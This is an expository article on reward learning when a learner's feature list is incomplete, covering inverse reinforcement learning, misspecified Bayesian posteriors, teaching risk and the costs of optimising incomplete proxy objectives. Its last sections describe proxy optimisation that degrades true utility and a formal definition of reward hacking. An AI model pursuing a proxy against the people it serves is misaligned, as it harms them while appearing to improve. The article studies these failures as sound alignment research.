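# Reward learning when the list of objective features is incomplete: expanding hypothesis spaces and explicit unknowns

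## Learning a reward from a fixed list of features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, which is a numerical score for how well things are going, and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In IRL, the program starts with a person's behaviour, such as driving a car or guiding a robot arm by hand, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would make sense. It can then pursue the same reward in situations the person never encountered.

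The classical methods, and much current work in robotics, start from a list of things the person might care about. The data determine only how much each item counts. If the person cares about something not on the list, more data of the same kind will not add it. A good deal of research now studies what goes wrong in that case and what a designer can do about it, and all of it builds on the same standard set-up.

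### States, trajectories and features

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's lane on a highway and the positions of the cars around it. Actions lead from one state to the next, often partly by chance. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, usually with a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) that makes later steps count for less.

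Writing a reward function by hand is hard, even for a familiar task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right trade-off between these things. Copying the driver's actions avoids this problem but fails in new places. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robot that has learned to turn right at a certain junction has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. If the robot has instead learned to favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere in the city.

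A feature is a measurable property of a state or trajectory on which the reward may depend, such as a speed limit or a stop sign. The feature list is the finite set of features that the learner's reward can use. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm that moves cups three features: the sum of its squared velocities, the distance between cup and table, and a penalty that grows as the cup comes within a set radius of a laptop.

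The usual reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

Here φ(τ) holds the total of each feature along the trajectory, and w holds one weight per feature. The designer supplies φ, and the learning algorithm finds w.

### Why matching the totals is enough

Abbeel and Ng's method relies on the reward being linear in the features. The expected reward of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the vector of average discounted feature totals that π produces. If a learner's policy has the same totals as the expert's, it earns the same expected reward under the expert's true weights, even though the learner does not know them, just as two shopping baskets with the same quantity of every item cost the same whatever the prices are. If the two sets of totals are within a distance ε of each other and the true weight vector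 has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, measures that policy's feature totals, and repeats. It stops when the margin falls to ε, at which point some mixture of the policies it has found comes within ε of the expert's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes at most a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than the length of the feature list.

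The learner may never find the true weights, though. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many different weight vectors lead to policies with the same feature totals. A vector of zeros makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that several policies can also share one set of feature totals.

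The argument assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng also considered the case where the true reward equals w·φ plus a leftover term in each state. Their algorithm then falls short of the expert by an additional amount at most proportional to the largest value of that term. This bound is useful when the omitted features matter little, but it guarantees very little when they include what the person cares about most.

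### Noisy choices and Bayes' rule

People do not carry out their own preferences perfectly, so a learner needs a model of how choices relate to rewards. The common one is noisily rational choice, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β:

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(τ′)), where the sum runs over all the options τ′

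At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this model in IRL to two papers. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) placed an explicit prior on rewards, assigning each one a probability before seeing any data. Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential form from feature matching in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the expert's average feature totals. The one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those totals, is exponential in w·φ(τ), at least where the same action always has the same result.

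Given the choice model, Bayes' rule turns a set of observed trajectories D into probabilities for the weights:

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) × P(τ₁ | w, β) × P(τ₂ | w, β) × …

A toy case shows how this method, Bayesian IRL, behaves. The only feature is time spent in the right lane, and the learner starts with equal probabilities for a weight of +1 and a weight of −1. The driver faces two routes that differ by one unit of right-lane time and takes the one with more. At β = 1 that choice has probability 0.73 under +1 and 0.27 under −1, so the learner's probability for +1 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.88, and after five it is 0.99, so seeing the same choice repeated is enough to make the learner nearly certain.

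Doubling every weight in w and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β can be interpreted only once the length of w is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore give every weight vector length 1. β then measures how consistently the person's choices follow the best reward the learner can express. This is only apparent rationality, because the learner judges the choices against its own list of features, and a perfectly consistent person can look erratic if that list is wrong.

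### What the learner can and cannot believe

The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions to which the learner assigns nonzero probability. With a fixed list of features, it contains only weighted sums of those features. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a function that starts at zero probability stays at zero.

A learner's model is misspecified when the truth lies outside it. The model may lack the person's true objective. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, someone pushes a robot's arm down because cups should stay near the table, but the robot's model has no term for distance to the table. The model may also be wrong about how the person chooses what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that someone who wants to teach a robot should give instructive demonstrations rather than act as an expert would alone.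 A learner that assumes ordinary expert behaviour will misinterpret those demonstrations. In both cases, the learner's probabilities still add up to one over the hypotheses it has, so it can grow confident in a wrong answer.

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward's parameters θ. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game, θ is first drawn from a set Θ, and both players know the prior over that set. Both gain when the machine understands the goal, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. Early examples were tiny, but in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal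 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Θ is still fixed before play begins, however, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the prior that both players know. Even a very large Θ can leave out what a person wants. Every one of the Minecraft goals is an arrangement of blocks in a grid, so no θ can express a player's preference about the order in which the walls go up.

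### Why designers fix the list

A short list needs little data. Abbeel and Ng proved that, to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe m trajectories, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

and k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear. As a practical estimate the bound is far too cautious. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and γ = 0.99. For those values the formula asks for about ten million trajectories to get within one unit of reward at 95% confidence; in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert, far fewer than simpler methods of copying the expert needed. The dependence on k is the useful part. Abbeel and Ng remark that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward function whatever. On their grid,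 even one feature per cell would mean 16,384 features in place of 64, and the bound would rise more than 256-fold.

Data are scarcest when a robot has to learn from its user on the spot. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a 2026 paper on robots that adapt to spoken or typed corrections, gives this scarcity as the reason for keeping the set of possible rewards low-dimensional.

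The result is also something a person can read. In a second experiment one of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned from 15 features of lane position and distance to the nearest car. It reproduced every style, as far as one could judge by watching. Some of the weights behind the learned policies were these:

| Style the author demonstrated | Collision | Off-road, left | Middle lane | Right lane |
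|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Someone checking the second row would see at once that this car's reward favors crashing. A neural network that maps camera images directly to steering commands has no such row to inspect. The weights still call for some caution, since other weights could have produced the same driving, and Abbeel and Ng claimed only that theirs generally made intuitive sense.

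### A robot carrying coffee

A robot carries a cup of coffee across a desk to a person. Its feature list has one feature, the average height of its arm along the trajectory τ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its hypothesis space is therefore the set of rewards R(τ) = w × height(τ), one for each value of the weight w.

An open laptop lies on the desk. Route A passes over it with the arm at height 0.2, and route B goes around it at height 0.5. Under the robot's formula, A is worth 0.2w and B is worth 0.5w. The person always prefers B because a spill would ruin the laptop, not because of the arm's height. The formula has no feature for distance to the laptop, and no value of w can represent it.

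Bobu and colleagues distinguish two responses to an incomplete list of features and regard them as complementary. A designer can add features to the list over time. The designer can also represent the unknown part of the objective explicitly in the model, so that the robot accounts for it before anyone has identified it.

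## What a learner concludes when a relevant feature is missing

Suppose the person guides the coffee robot's arm along route B, around the laptop, ten mornings in a row. Arm height is the only feature the robot can use to explain this. For simplicity, it considers only two hypotheses, that the person likes the arm high (w = +1) or likes it low (w = −1). It gives each a probability of one half and assumes the person's choices are noisily rational with β = 1.

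Route B is 0.3 higher than route A, so someone with w = +1 would take B with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.2) = 0.574, and someone with w = −1 would take it with probability 0.426. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of w = +1 by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e^0.3, or about 1.35. After five mornings the odds are 4.5 to 1. After ten they are e^3, or about 20 to 1, which is a 95% probability that the person likes the arm high. After twenty mornings the probability is 99.8%, even though the person has no opinion about the height of the arm.

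Then someone puts the laptop away. On the bare desk the robot expects a reward of about 0.9h for carrying the cup at height h, so it lifts the cup as high as the arm will go, which gives the cup further to fall. The result is worse if the laptop is on a tall stand, and the route over it takes the arm to 0.7 while the route around it stays at 0.5. The robot then carries coffee straight over the laptop because that route is higher. The person can keep correcting it, but each correction multiplies the odds for w = +1 by only e^−0.2, so it takes fifteen mornings at the new desk to bring the odds back to even. After that the robot starts to conclude that the person likes the arm low.

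### The same mistake on real robots

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, and the robot does have a feature for distance to the table, so it learns to move closer to the table.

A common rule for learning from such pushes shows how this comes about. After each one, the robot updates its weights by

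w′ = w + α(φ(corrected trajectory) − φ(planned trajectory))

where α sets the size of the step. Any listed feature that the push altered gets a new weight, whatever the reason for the push. To see how much this matters, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct an arm that was carrying a cup, and then worked out what a robot would have made of each push if it had known only some of the features. Pushes aimed at an unknown feature still moved the known ones by a noticeable amount. A robot that learned from all of them would have learned things nobody meant to teach.

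One remedy is to update only the feature that changed most. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this reduces unintended learning. The remedy cannot help much when the intended feature is missing from the list, because the learner then updates whichever wrong feature changed most.

Full demonstrations can mislead in the same way. In a later experiment by Bobu and colleagues, people steered the robot arm away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance to the laptop but none for distance to the person, and the two distances rose and fell together in these demonstrations. It inferred that people wanted it to avoid the laptop, and it became more certain with each demonstration that fit this explanation.

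### Where the probabilities settle

Statisticians have known since the 1960s what happens to such a learner in the long run. The result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis q predicts data that really come from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)), where the sum runs over all possible observations x

The divergence is zero when q gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. In the coffee example, p gives route B a probability of 1. The divergence of w = +1 is log(1/0.574) = 0.554, and that of w = −1 is log(1/0.426) = 0.854. The difference, 0.3, is the amount each choice of B adds to the log odds.

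In general, when observations are independent, the log odds between two hypotheses grow on average by the difference between their divergences with each observation. Even a small difference therefore eventually produces overwhelming odds for the better hypothesis, whether or not it is any good. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior (the probabilities after the data) ends up inside the set of hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer models and worked out how fast the posterior converges. Their conditions include independent observations from one unchanging source and at least one hypothesis with a finite divergence, meaning that it does not rule out something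 that actually happens.

Which hypothesis comes closest depends on the situations in the data as well as on the person. Suppose the laptop is on the desk on some mornings, at random. The person takes route B on those mornings and route A on the others because it is quicker. Each B adds 0.3 to the log odds for w = +1, and each A subtracts 0.3. Even if the person's preferences stay the same, the robot ends up sure that the person likes the arm high when the laptop is out on 60% of mornings, and sure of the opposite when it is out on 40%.

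At exactly 50%, the two hypotheses are equally close, and the log odds drift up and down like a running tally of coin tosses. Given enough mornings, the robot will become nearly certain of one answer, then of the other, and will keep alternating forever. Berk's paper contains a similar example of a posterior that never settles.

The mix of data matters in the same way when developers train language models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without first fitting a separate reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the closest reward the model can express. The closest reward is again the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

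Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number. Turning the number up makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, with the third in between. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, people mostly prefer the first, so training turns the number up. The second answer, which is the best, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below the untrained model's. This happens even with unlimited comparisons that follow the true rewards. However, the example is tiny, and the analysis assumes that training keeps the model close to where it started.

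A learner that acts on its conclusions affects what data it sees next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best given how often the learner has taken each action so far. For example, a robot that already favours high routes will mostly learn how the person reacts to high routes.

### Why uncertainty about the weights does not help

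Bayesian IRL keeps a spread of probabilities, which is an advantage in some cases. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, calls this a key step. For example, if people like answers that contain a few emojis, a learner that settles on a single estimate may conclude that they like the emojis themselves. A learner that keeps several explanations open is safer. Dragan adds that uncertainty does not correct for systematic bias in the feedback.

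It does not make up for a missing feature either. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that these methods treat a person's input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

On its first morning, the coffee robot is as uncertain as its model allows, with even odds on w = +1 and w = −1. If it averages over the two, every height is worth zero, so it has no reason to avoid the route over the laptop. If it plans for the worse of the two, a route at height h is worth −h, so it takes the lowest route, which goes over the laptop. It could ask whether the person likes the arm high or low, but neither answer would include anything about the laptop.

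After ten mornings even this uncertainty is nearly gone. Under w = +1, which now has 95% of the probability, the person should take B about six times in ten, and the chance of the observed ten out of ten is only 0.4%. The posterior doesn't reflect this poor fit, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. A separate check on how well the best hypothesis fits can sometimes reveal a missing feature. It would fail here if the designer also let the robot estimate β, because the choices would then fit a person who likes height and chooses very consistently.

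If the laptop is on the list from the start, the robot can also consider a third hypothesis, that the person loses 0.3 whenever the cup passes over the laptop and does not care about height. This predicts the ten choices exactly as well as w = +1 does. The robot ends with 49% on each of these two hypotheses and 2% on w = −1, and more mornings at the same desk will never separate the top two. This uncertainty is useful because it gives the robot reason to ask about the laptop, or to wait for a desk where the path around the laptop is the lower one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this idea by steering a robot's questions towards features that earlier teaching left unsettled, though it also assumes an initial list of candidate features.

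Another of Dragan's examples is a robot that meets lava for the first time after training. Nothing in training showed whether lava was good or bad. If lava is on the feature list, the robot is still as uncertain about its weight as it was before training, and a cautious planner can avoid it. If lava is not on the list, the robot has no weight for it and so cannot represent that uncertainty.

### Teaching risk

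The loss a missing feature can cause depends on how much the person cares about that feature and how far the learner can stray without noticing. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, bound the loss using both factors. The true reward is w*·φ, where the weight vector w* has length 1. The learner sees Aφ instead of φ, where the matrix A, called the learner's worldview, may drop some features or blend several into one.

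If the average feature totals of two policies differ by a vector v with Av = 0, the learner cannot tell the policies apart. The teaching risk is the most that such an invisible difference can be worth, per unit of length:

ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

ρ lies between 0 and 1. When A simply drops features, ρ is the length of the part of w* that belongs to the dropped features. In the coffee example, the robot's only feature is height and the person cares only about the laptop, so ρ = 1.

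Suppose the learner's policy matches the teacher's feature totals in every respect that the learner can see. Then its true reward differs from the teacher's by at most

ρ × (distance between the two policies' feature totals)

If the match is only accurate to within ε, the difference is less than ε/σ + ρ × d. Here d is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector at right angles to every vector it maps to zero. When A only drops features, σ = 1.

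An example with two features shows that the loss can equal the bound. Suppose the features are keeping the cup level and keeping clear of the laptop, with true weights 0.8 and 0.6, and the totals a robot can reach fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The best policy has totals (0.8, 0.6) and a true reward of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A robot with only levelness on its list observes only the levelness total of 0.8, which it can match with totals of (0.8, −0.6). The cup is just as level, but the arm goes near the laptop and the true reward is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The teaching risk is 0.6 and the two pairs of totals are 1.2 apart, so the bound allows a loss of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which equals the actual loss of 1 − 0.28.

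The teacher also looks less than competent in this example, because a robot that sees only levelness can work out that a total of 1 was possible and the teacher reached 0.8. Haug and colleagues prove more generally that whenever ρ is above zero, the truly best policy falls short of the maximum possible total under any reward that the learner could use to tell policies apart, provided the reachable totals form a solid shape with a smooth edge. If ρ is small, the shortfall is small for at least one such reward.

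When a learner cannot see a relevant feature, a deliberately mediocre demonstration can guarantee a better result than an expert one. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells with rewards that rise from left to right: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert walks to the right-hand end and shuttles between the last two cells. A learner that does the same at the left-hand end matches the expert on the one feature it can see, but earns the lowest reward in the corridor. A teacher who knows what the learner cannot see does better by shuttling between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. At worst, the learner then shuttles between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour.

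The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the learner's invisible errors go in the most harmful direction. Haug and colleagues tested it on grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features, giving learners random worldviews of every size from 1 to 100 dimensions. Performance varied less from learner to learner as the teaching risk fell, as the theory predicts. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, especially where later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones. In that case, a learner needs to know of only one good cell, even a distant one. A learner with a high teaching risk may therefore still do well, though the bound doesn't guarantee it.

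### Missing features and wrong models of choice

A wrong model of how people choose can also mislead a learner, even when the list of features is complete. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk.

In a longer example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on her choices with a model in which people act optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the learner was very confident that the finished task mattered less to her than the effort. When she did the task, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole episode to noise. A second learner, whose model allowed for people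 giving extra weight to the present, never became confident that she did not care about finishing the task.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of error on its own. Their learner can consider every possible reward function on the given states and actions, so a feature is missing only if the description of the states leaves it out. The learner assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by a rule f, but they actually follow another rule, g. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. Skalse and Abate ask when R′ is as good as R*.

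Some errors are harmless. According to a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, also titled *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that assumes noisily rational choice can have the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly. No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. The main weakness of the analysis, according to the summary, is that it sorts learned rewards only into right and wrong, so a slight error counts the same as a disastrous one.

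The two kinds of error need different repairs, but they can produce the same symptoms. In the desk example, the laptop is out on half the mornings. The person always goes around it when it is there and takes the quick route when it is not. A robot that knows only about height sees A and B equally often, so the best-fitting value of β is zero, which means the person appears to choose at random. A designer who attributes this to carelessness will work on the model of choice, but the robot needs a feature for the laptop.

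A designer can also make the opposite mistake and add a feature when none is missing. Suppose the robot does have a feature for distance to the laptop, but a colleague has borrowed the laptop. The person guiding the arm has not noticed and steers it around the empty spot as usual. Neither height nor distance to the laptop explains the detour, so the designer adds a feature for distance from that part of the desk. From then on the robot avoids the empty spot, although the list was complete and the mistake was to assume that the person knew where the laptop was. Telling the person that the laptop is gone would show whether a false belief caused the detour, because someone who had only been avoiding the laptop would then take the direct route, while someone with another reason to avoid the spot would still go around it.

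Some cases have no such test. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts what he does across a wide range of situations, real and imagined. They argue that standard IRL would therefore miss his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical scenarios.

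## What it costs to optimise an incomplete objective

The coffee robot went wrong because it misread the person. A system can also do harm when everything in its objective matters to the person and is weighted correctly, but the objective leaves out other things the person cares about. Improving the listed things may use up the time, space or money that the omitted things depend on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to find out when optimising an incomplete objective leaves the person worse off.

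### Attributes that share a budget

The model describes each state s of the world by L features, called attributes. The person's utility, U(s), measures how good the state is and rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world is at the limit, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

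A robot acts on the person's behalf. Its proxy objective depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise assume only that the robot changes the world gradually, respects the constraint and, given enough time, raises the proxy as high as possible.

Their example is a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

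To put numbers on this, suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares already add up to 100. If the system draws equally on the two unlisted attributes to raise the two listed ones, the site passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
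|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile, because raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 points of the budget, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Beyond the middle row, each further gain in the proxy lowers utility. The last 1% of the proxy score does the most harm, adding 0.14 to the proxy and taking 1.86 off utility. Designers who watched only the proxy would miss this loss because the proxy rises throughout.

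In this example, the site's final utility rises with the number of attributes in the proxy, from 10 with one to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Whether the designers end up better off also depends on where the attributes start. If all four had started at 3, for a utility of 12, even the two-attribute proxy would have ended with a higher utility.

### When every omission is costly

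Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If diversity were still above its lowest value, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed budget on ad revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the final state would not have been the best one for the proxy.

This need not be a disaster. A floor may be quite comfortable, and an attribute at its floor may be a fair price for the rest. Theorem 2 therefore asks when the harm has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation u-costly if it is guaranteed to bring utility down to u or lower. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

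- For every u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, which means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges.
- For every u, every proxy that omits at least one attribute and every attribute it omits, optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor of that attribute is low enough.

The proof that compactness leads to costly optimisation is short. For any utility level u, however low, the set of states with utility at least u is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unlisted attribute in that state, which its low floor allows, frees resources to raise a listed one. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state with utility at least u. However it searches, a robot that keeps raising the proxy score eventually passes that maximum too, and from then on utility must be below u.

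A smaller example shows what the requirement of a low floor rules out. The recommendation site cannot show unlimited harm, because a square rises with its attribute only above zero, so the model needs a floor at zero. Let two attributes x and y share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, and let utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that each further loss of either does more harm than the last. The robot's list contains only x, so it lowers y to its floor b and raises x to 10 − b. If b is 5, this is the best possible state, with a utility of about −0.01. If b is 0, utility is about −1. If b is −5, which might stand for a debt, utility is about −148, and at −10 it is about −22,000. The requirement excludes worlds in which the neglected attribute reaches its floor before serious harm occurs.

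Compactness excludes worlds where a trade stays worthwhile forever. If the utility is 2x + y and the budget is unchanged, every unit moved from y to x raises utility by 1, however far the robot goes. A robot that optimises a list containing only x therefore keeps raising utility, while one that optimises a list containing only y lowers it without limit. Without compactness, some incomplete proxies are still dangerous, but there is no longer a guarantee that all of them are.

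How worrying the theorem is depends mostly on how low the omitted attributes can fall. The coffee robot can ruin a laptop only once, and that loss may or may not outweigh years of coffee delivered on time. If the omitted attribute is a person's life or a bank's stability, the lowest value is bad enough to matter in most cases. The user has to judge which kind of attribute the list omits, because the model doesn't specify it.

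### Changing the list in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not conclude that people should give up on incomplete objectives. Their remedy uses a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the utility gained per unit of budget when the robot spends slightly more on that attribute. On the recommendation site it equals 1/(2sᵢ), which is 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and 0.07 for an attribute at 7. Proposition 1 guarantees compactness if utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of the budget, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. These are the usual conditions of diminishing returns and rising budget use per unit.

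The person can now inspect the world at regular intervals and, each time, keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Inspections alone don't help in the worst case, because between two of them a robot could increase its proxy score by raising ad revenue slightly while destroying most of the community's well-being. Proposition 3 shows that if the person has to allow for such a robot, the best they can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately.

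Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never changes an attribute more than it needs to for the proxy score it reaches. For example, it cuts diversity only when it needs to make room for advertising. In Theorem 3, the person lists the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and sets the proxy equal to the true utility with every unlisted attribute frozen at its present value. If there is a strict gap between the sensitivities on the list and those off it, any change such a robot makes within some neighbourhood of the present state that raises the proxy also raises true utility. Proposition 4 extends this result to repeated updates. Utility keeps rising as long as the person keeps updating the list and the robot cannot leave the neighbourhood before the next inspection.

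On the recommendation site, the rule initially picks revenue and engagement, as the designers did. When all four attributes reach 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and no exchange is worth making. A designer who stops the system there gets the maximum utility of 20. The designers' original list therefore worked well for the first half of the optimisation, and the harm came from continuing to use it after that.

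The result depends on the system drawing equally on diversity and well-being. An efficient system might instead leave diversity at 7 and take everything from well-being. Revenue, engagement and well-being would then converge at about 4.1, with a utility of 19.4. Three attributes would tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two, so Theorem 3 offers no further guarantee. Proposition 5 still allows improvement by using a different rule, under which the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant. Here the system would even out revenue and diversity at about 5.7 each, raising utility to 19.7, and further rounds would bring it closer to 20. This rule requires the extra assumption that the robot can leave the unlisted attributes alone. Penalties on side effects are meant to achieve this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell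 expect it to remain hard to do robustly.

The assumption of slow change is easier to check. Suppose the site changes at a steady pace and reaches its best state after five weeks. Utility is back at 16 after ten weeks and falls to 14.1 about a week later. Designers who check every four weeks find utility at 19.8 and then at 18.5, so they have a fair chance to react. Designers who check once a quarter see the site only after the damage is complete. In the model, they could still add diversity and well-being to the list and have the system rebuild both, since every change is reversible, but a real community that has left the site may not come back.

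The most demanding assumption is that the designers can see every attribute. They left out community well-being because they could hardly measure it, yet the remedy requires them to know its level at each inspection and how much of the budget it uses. If they can judge everything except well-being, they will stop the system when the sum of the other three attributes peaks. Revenue and engagement are then at 6.3 each and the other two at 3.2 each, for a true utility of 19. The loss is small because diversity, which they can judge, happens to fall together with well-being. If they can judge only revenue and engagement, they see only improvement and end with a true utility of 14.1. Revising the list therefore works only when people can recognise a loss in the missing attribute, even if they could not have specified it beforehand.

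### Can a gap in the objective be harmless?

A designer might hope to avoid all this supervision by leaving out only things that can never cause trouble. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how much this would require. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

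where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. In other words, some switch from one policy to another improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The person values each clean room at 1. If the designer forgets the kitchen and the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable. A choice that scores higher on the proxy gains at least one listed room and loses at most the kitchen, so the total value to the person can't fall. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the person values more. As a rule of thumb for this house, an omission is safe if all the omitted items together are worth no more than any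 single item on the list.

Even the safe omission is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 1, while one that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails has an average true value of 0.5. Without the kitchen on the list, the first robot scores 0 and the second still averages 0.5, so the incomplete objective ranks the worse robot higher.

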